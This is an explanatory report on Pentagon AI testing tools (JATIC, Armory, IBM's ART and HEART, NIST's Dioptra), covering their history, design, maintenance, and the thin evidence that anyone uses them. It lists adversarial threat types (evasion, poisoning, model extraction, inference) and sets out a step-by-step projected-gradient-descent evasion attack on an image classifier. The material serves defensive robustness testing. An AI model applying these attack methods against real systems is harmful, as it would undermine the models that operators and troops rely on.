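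DoD's independent operational test office cut its staff after a May 2025 order from Hegseth. Remaining staff told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they had more programs to cover, some outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026). In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs on one of DoD's faster acquisition routes, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

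The responsible AI staff is also short of people. It had filled 3 of its 10 authorized positions as of February, and 29 of the Pathway's 64 efforts were incomplete as of April, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). This affects weapons directly, since the directive requires their AI to be consistent with the Pathway. GAO's October report also covered projects that, according to officials, did not always closely follow DoD's AI guidelines. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) notes that target recognition was among the projects GAO surveyed.

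JATIC could ease a small part of this shortage by making tests easy to repeat. But the operational test office is short of experts who can judge a whole weapon program, and no model testing tool can replace them. Better testing need not slow the department down. In a separate report, GAO noted that programs had blamed delays partly on problems they discovered during testing, and argued that a more proactive approach to testing could help deliver weapons faster.

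### What image tools offer for generative AI

The 30-day target applies to frontier models. JATIC's image tools are less useful for these, but some of the methods could carry over. Many frontier models accept images, so a tester could ask one to count the trucks in a picture, add haze with NRTK and see how the count changes. The tester would need a wrapper that converts the model's written answer into a form a metric can score. The same setup could then test each new version, which matters because, as Kane and Chaudhry point out, generative models change constantly and do many different tasks.

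Answers are harder to score when there is no single correct one. A count of trucks in a picture can be checked against the actual number, but two good planners may recommend different routes or targets. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024) describes research for DoD that tried a common testing framework on language models and models that analyze radio signals. It calls for further study of metrics, data sets and ways to balance results across tasks whose objectives may conflict.

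Kane and Chaudhry also worry that operators may be too willing to accept a wrong target when a generative model presents it in fluent prose with precise coordinates. DoD would have to test operators and the model together to find out how often this happens. CDAO classifies that work as human systems integration testing, which is outside JATIC's scope.

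## How does JATIC compare with Dioptra and Armory, and what have outsiders said about it?

Armory is now one of JATIC's tools. NIST's Dioptra is a separate testing platform that overlaps with JATIC mainly in adversarial attacks. Most published comments on JATIC come from the companies that build it, and independent judgments are scarce.

### How Armory became part of JATIC

Armory came out of a DARPA research program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). Most defenses against adversarial attacks worked only against particular attacks, and researchers often tested them with simple measures that might have little to do with security. GARD sought defenses against broad categories of attack, according to DARPA's *GARD*, and needed a testbed to compare them in realistic scenarios. The defense contractor Two Six Technologies developed Armory as that testbed. IBM, Google Research,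 the University of Chicago and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, also worked on GARD's tools.

To use the original Armory, a researcher wrote a configuration file that specified the test. Armory then ran the test on the researcher's computer or in the cloud, inside a container (a package of software with everything it needs to run), and saved the results. Attacks and defenses had a standard form, so a researcher could try a new defense against different attacks without rewriting it, according to the project description on *armory-testbed*, a page in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software.

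GARD also produced APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well printed patches fool object detectors in the real world. Data like this helps with one problem in the drone example, which is that the software only pasted a patch into stored pictures.

In 2023 Two Six copied Armory's code to start a version for JATIC, and explained its plans to JATIC's leaders in its *Armory open-source strategy*. The company had expected the copy to "diverge radically" from the original, and reported that this had happened. It first kept the new code on a closed server because CDAO had not decided how JATIC should handle open-source software. It planned to replace the original on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, with the JATIC version by the end of the year.

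The replacement went ahead as armory-library, an ordinary Python library that testers can call from their own code without using Armory's containers. Two Six Technologies' *armory-library* describes itself as the successor to the GARD version and acknowledges a DARPA contract and a US Army contract marked "JATIC". A notice on the original now tells anyone outside GARD to use the new library.

### How the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and HEART fit in

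Armory runs attacks, but it takes their basic design from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). IBM started ART and moved it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, in July 2020. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* lists four kinds of threat:

- Evasion: an attacker alters the input to change the model's output.
- Poisoning: an attacker alters the training data to gain control over the model.
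- Extraction: an attacker steals a model by sending it many queries.
- Inference: an attacker learns private facts about the training data.

ART has 39 attack modules and 29 defense modules, according to the Linux Foundation's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*.

Armory's sample test shows how an evasion attack works. It uses a classifier of food photographs and a standard attack called projected gradient descent:

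1. The software calculates whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would increase the model's error.
2. It moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error.
3. If a pixel is now further from its original value than a set limit, the software moves it back to the limit.
4. It repeats these steps, then compares the model's accuracy on the original and altered pictures.

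With a limit of, say, 8 out of 255 brightness levels, a person might not notice any change. The tester can raise the limit to see how quickly accuracy falls, much as NRTK's users do with haze. This is a white-box attack, which needs access to the model's internal workings. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, so it is more practical when a vendor won't share the model itself.

IBM built the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART), a version of ART for JATIC. It contains selected ART methods, adapted to the MAITE interfaces. *Introduction to HEART* groups the methods by whether an attacker could carry them out physically, what kind of change they make, and whether they are white-box or black-box. HEART also records metadata about each test and has a graphical interface for people who write little code, according to IBM's *Hardened Extension of the Adversarial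 Robustness Toolbox (HEART)*.

A shorter list of attacks helps testers without a background in the field choose one. But a model that resists every attack in HEART could still fail against one that IBM left out.

### Is Armory still maintained?

Armory-library is still available, but Two Six seems to have stopped issuing new versions, though it had promised JATIC's other contractors at least one a quarter. piwheels' *armory-library* lists 12 releases, from August 2023 to June 26, 2024. In mid-2026, depscope's automated index page, *armory-library*, still listed the June 2024 release as the latest and rated the package's health at 39 out of 100, with a caution about using it.

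Three people still made 73 changes to the code in the year to July 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, but Two Six did not publish a release that included them. The loss of DARPA money may be part of the reason. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, when the program was ending, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*.

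A tester who installs armory-library today may need older versions of the libraries it depends on, which could conflict with the model under test. HEART looks like the safer choice for a new project. It had reached version 0.5.0 by September 2025, according to *heart-library*, more than a year after Armory's last release.

### What Dioptra does

Dioptra began at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence as a testbed for attacks on machine learning and defenses against them. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes a modular design that lets researchers swap datasets, models, attacks and defenses. The original Armory did much the same.

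NIST first built Dioptra for image classifiers. It measured the effects of evasion and poisoning attacks, and of "oracle" attacks, which are meant to reveal a model's training data or parameters, according to SC Magazine's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*. NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, also expected users to add tests of qualities other than security.

NIST now presents Dioptra as a platform for testing whether AI is trustworthy in general, including whether it is safe, explainable, fair and protective of privacy. Dioptra doesn't necessarily come with a good test for each of these. Users can add tests as plugins, so what Dioptra can measure depends partly on which plugins they have.

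An organization installs Dioptra on its own computers. Users work with it through a web interface, a Python program or a REST API, a standard way for other software to send it requests. They describe each experiment in a short text file that combines several components. Dioptra runs the experiment, keeps a history of its inputs and saves a snapshot so that others can repeat it. A year later, that history should still show which version of a vehicle detector failed the patch test.

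According to NIST's *Dioptra*, version 1.1.0 requires users to log in, but controls on what each user can access are still "coming soon". Sharing one installation could therefore be a problem for a defense laboratory that tests models from competing vendors.

NIST expects developers, organizations buying AI, and auditors to test models with Dioptra. It also intends the tool for researchers, organizers of AI competitions, and red teams, which attack systems to find their weaknesses.

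Dioptra supports the Measure function of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. The framework's other functions are Govern, Map and Manage. An organization identifies its risks under Map, analyzes and tracks them under Measure, and decides what to do about them under Manage. *Dioptra Test Platform*, a 2024 catalog entry from the Department of Commerce, describes Dioptra as tracking "identified AI risks". NIST's description of version 1.1.0 replaces that phrase with "potential benefits and negative consequences".

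NIST released Dioptra 1.1.0 on February 19, 2026, a month after version 1.0, and it was still the latest version in May (PyPI, 2026). In July, NIST also launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The program starts with quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*).

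### How the three compare

| | JATIC | Dioptra | Armory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | CDAO, now the Super Intelligence Office | NIST | Two Six Technologies, with DARPA and JATIC funding |
| Purpose | Test AI models for DoD | Run and track tests of trustworthy AI | Measure how models and defenses hold up under attack |
| Form | Python libraries, with graphical interfaces for some | Testbed with a web interface and REST API | Testbed at first, now a Python library |
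| Failures tested | Poor data, natural changes, adversarial attacks | Attacks at first, others through plugins | Adversarial attacks |
| Users | DoD programs, laboratories, industry and academia | Developers, buyers, auditors, researchers and red teams | GARD researchers at first, now anyone testing a model |
| Policy served | DoD's responsible AI policy and testing guidance, which do not require it | Measure function of NIST's voluntary framework | None directly |
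| Latest known release | DataEval 1.2.1, November 10, 2026 | Version 1.1.0, February 19, 2026 | Version 24.6.1, June 26, 2024 |

JATIC and Dioptra overlap most in testing image models against attacks. Both also try to make parts interchangeable, JATIC through MAITE and Dioptra through a type system that checks whether plugins fit together. The biggest difference is that JATIC gives testers separate tools for particular jobs, while Dioptra gives them a place to run experiments and keep the records.

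CDAO recommended JATIC's libraries for organizations that already had a commercial platform for managing models, such as Databricks or SageMaker. Its RAVEN product, for organizations without such a platform, is closer to Dioptra. JATIC has the advantage for natural robustness because of NRTK, since NIST doesn't mention anything similar in its description of Dioptra.

Armory works with several of JATIC's other tools. It has used ART from early on, and armory-library lists XAITK's saliency software among the packages it can use. Dioptra's connection with JATIC is less clear. NIST's description of Dioptra mentions neither JATIC nor Armory, the descriptions of armory-library and HEART don't mention Dioptra, and none of them gives an example of joint use.

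JATIC's tools could probably work with Dioptra, because Dioptra can import existing Python packages. A tester could write a plugin that passes a detector and a set of images to HEART, runs an attack and returns the score for Dioptra to store. Dioptra and Armory also share some expertise. Seven of the 12 authors listed for Dioptra 1.1.0 have MITRE email addresses, and MITRE staff contributed code to Armory.

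### What contractors have said about JATIC

The most favorable accounts of JATIC come from contractors, who know the software well but have a financial interest in its success. MetroStar's *Integrating AI into Government Agencies* describes JATIC as "a pivotal initiative" that significantly improves the safety, efficiency and effectiveness of military operations. Testing a model alone could not establish this claim. MetroStar would need to show that a military unit performed better because somebody had used JATIC's tools.

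Kitware more cautiously describes broad availability across DoD as a goal. In 2024, it said its next year of work would support efforts to move the tools into "more operational environments" and increase their adoption. This suggests that adoption was still a concern two years after CDAO asked industry for prototypes.

IBM designed HEART with drones and surveillance in mind, according to *DATAWorks*, a page for a talk about adversarial testing. The page does not identify a drone program that has used HEART.

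### What DARPA and other officials have said

In March 2024, Matt Turek, then deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said of GARD that "some of those tools and capabilities have been provided to CDAO", DefenseScoop reported. He did not name JATIC, but Armory was probably among the tools, since JATIC was already paying for its development.

Turek called CDAO a natural partner because it could spread DARPA's research across the department and adapt it to military needs. This supports the idea behind JATIC, but Turek was giving his view of where research should go next, and his own agency had produced the research. He did not report how well the tools worked once CDAO had them.

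*GARD* (2022), from DoD's operational test office (DOT&E), describes Armory and ART and encourages researchers to use them. It doesn't mention JATIC, but that means little because DOT&E published it in May 2022, three months before Elliott presented JATIC.

### What independent sources add

Independent sources provide some context for JATIC but little direct evaluation of it. The trade press covered its start, but Bennet's 2022 article on the contract opportunity appeared before there were any prototypes to assess.

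The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) covers the Air Force. Without mentioning JATIC, its committee divides AI into single elements (such as a target detector), independent systems that combine several parts, and systems in which people and AI work jointly. It argues that each needs different testing. Elements need tests in isolation, which supports CDAO's decision to build tools for models alone. But the committee also calls for tests of the wider systems, including the people in them, which JATIC doesn't provide.

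A more recent view comes from *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), by a Navy engineering officer who is independent of JATIC's developers but not of DoD. Courtney does not mention JATIC when discussing testing standards, but does name the Responsible AI Toolkit and says that DoD's acquisition staff have not adopted it uniformly. Two of Courtney's points help explain what JATIC could and could not change.

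The first is that each military service sets its own standard for sufficient evidence, such as how many samples a test needs. If the Air Force certifies a model that monitors aircraft engines, the Navy does not even have to review the Air Force's evidence before using the model on ship turbines. JATIC could help both services run the same test, but they would still have to agree on which tests count and what score is good enough.

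Courtney also addresses demand for tools such as HEART and Armory. Neither DoD's operational testing manual nor the fiscal 2026 defense authorization law makes adversarial red-teaming a formal phase of model testing, so a system could pass its tests and still be "adversarially fragile". The weapons directive requires resilience to attack, but only for certain weapons. Courtney wants every AI program to pass an adversarial test before it leaves model testing, with the results recorded in a standard document that accompanies the model. Such a rule would give far more programs a reason to use JATIC's attack tools, though they could also choose ART or Dioptra.

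DoD has also paid for related research outside JATIC. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), sponsored by the operational test office, covers robustness tests for an optical sensor, as well as a tool called Coverage of Data Explorer. These subjects are close to those of NRTK and DataEval. Some duplication can be useful in research, but this overlap suggests that JATIC has not become the only place where DoD develops testing methods.

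### What evidence there is of use

Public evidence that people use JATIC's tools is limited, and the best figures are for Armory. Ecosyste.ms reported 61 PyPI downloads of armory-library in a month in mid-2025, and depscope reported three a week by mid-2026. Ecosyste.ms separately reported 227 downloads in a month for the older GARD version, which Two Six had told most people to stop using.

Download counts are a poor measure of users. Automated systems may download the same package many times, which inflates the count. A DoD laboratory could also download a package once and share it on an internal network, which would add only one download to the public count however many people used that copy.

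Bug reports and requests are slightly better evidence, since people usually have to try the software before writing them. By July 2025, only five people had opened public issues for armory-library, and at least four of them worked for Two Six. Thirteen people had opened issues for the GARD version. But Two Six had planned to keep issues from JATIC's private server off GitHub, so DoD testers may have reported problems that outsiders cannot see.

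In October 2023 MITRE also listed JATIC's testing tools on its portal for capstone projects, which students usually complete near the end of a degree. This may be a sign of interest from education, but the listing shows only that someone proposed a project, and students may not have taken it up.

The strongest evidence would be a named DoD program that used JATIC to find a fault and then changed its model or plans. Kitware's account of JATIC and the documentation for HEART and armory-library don't name one. Some defense programs have good reason to keep test results secret, so JATIC may have users who cannot discuss it publicly. The public record is too thin to tell how many.
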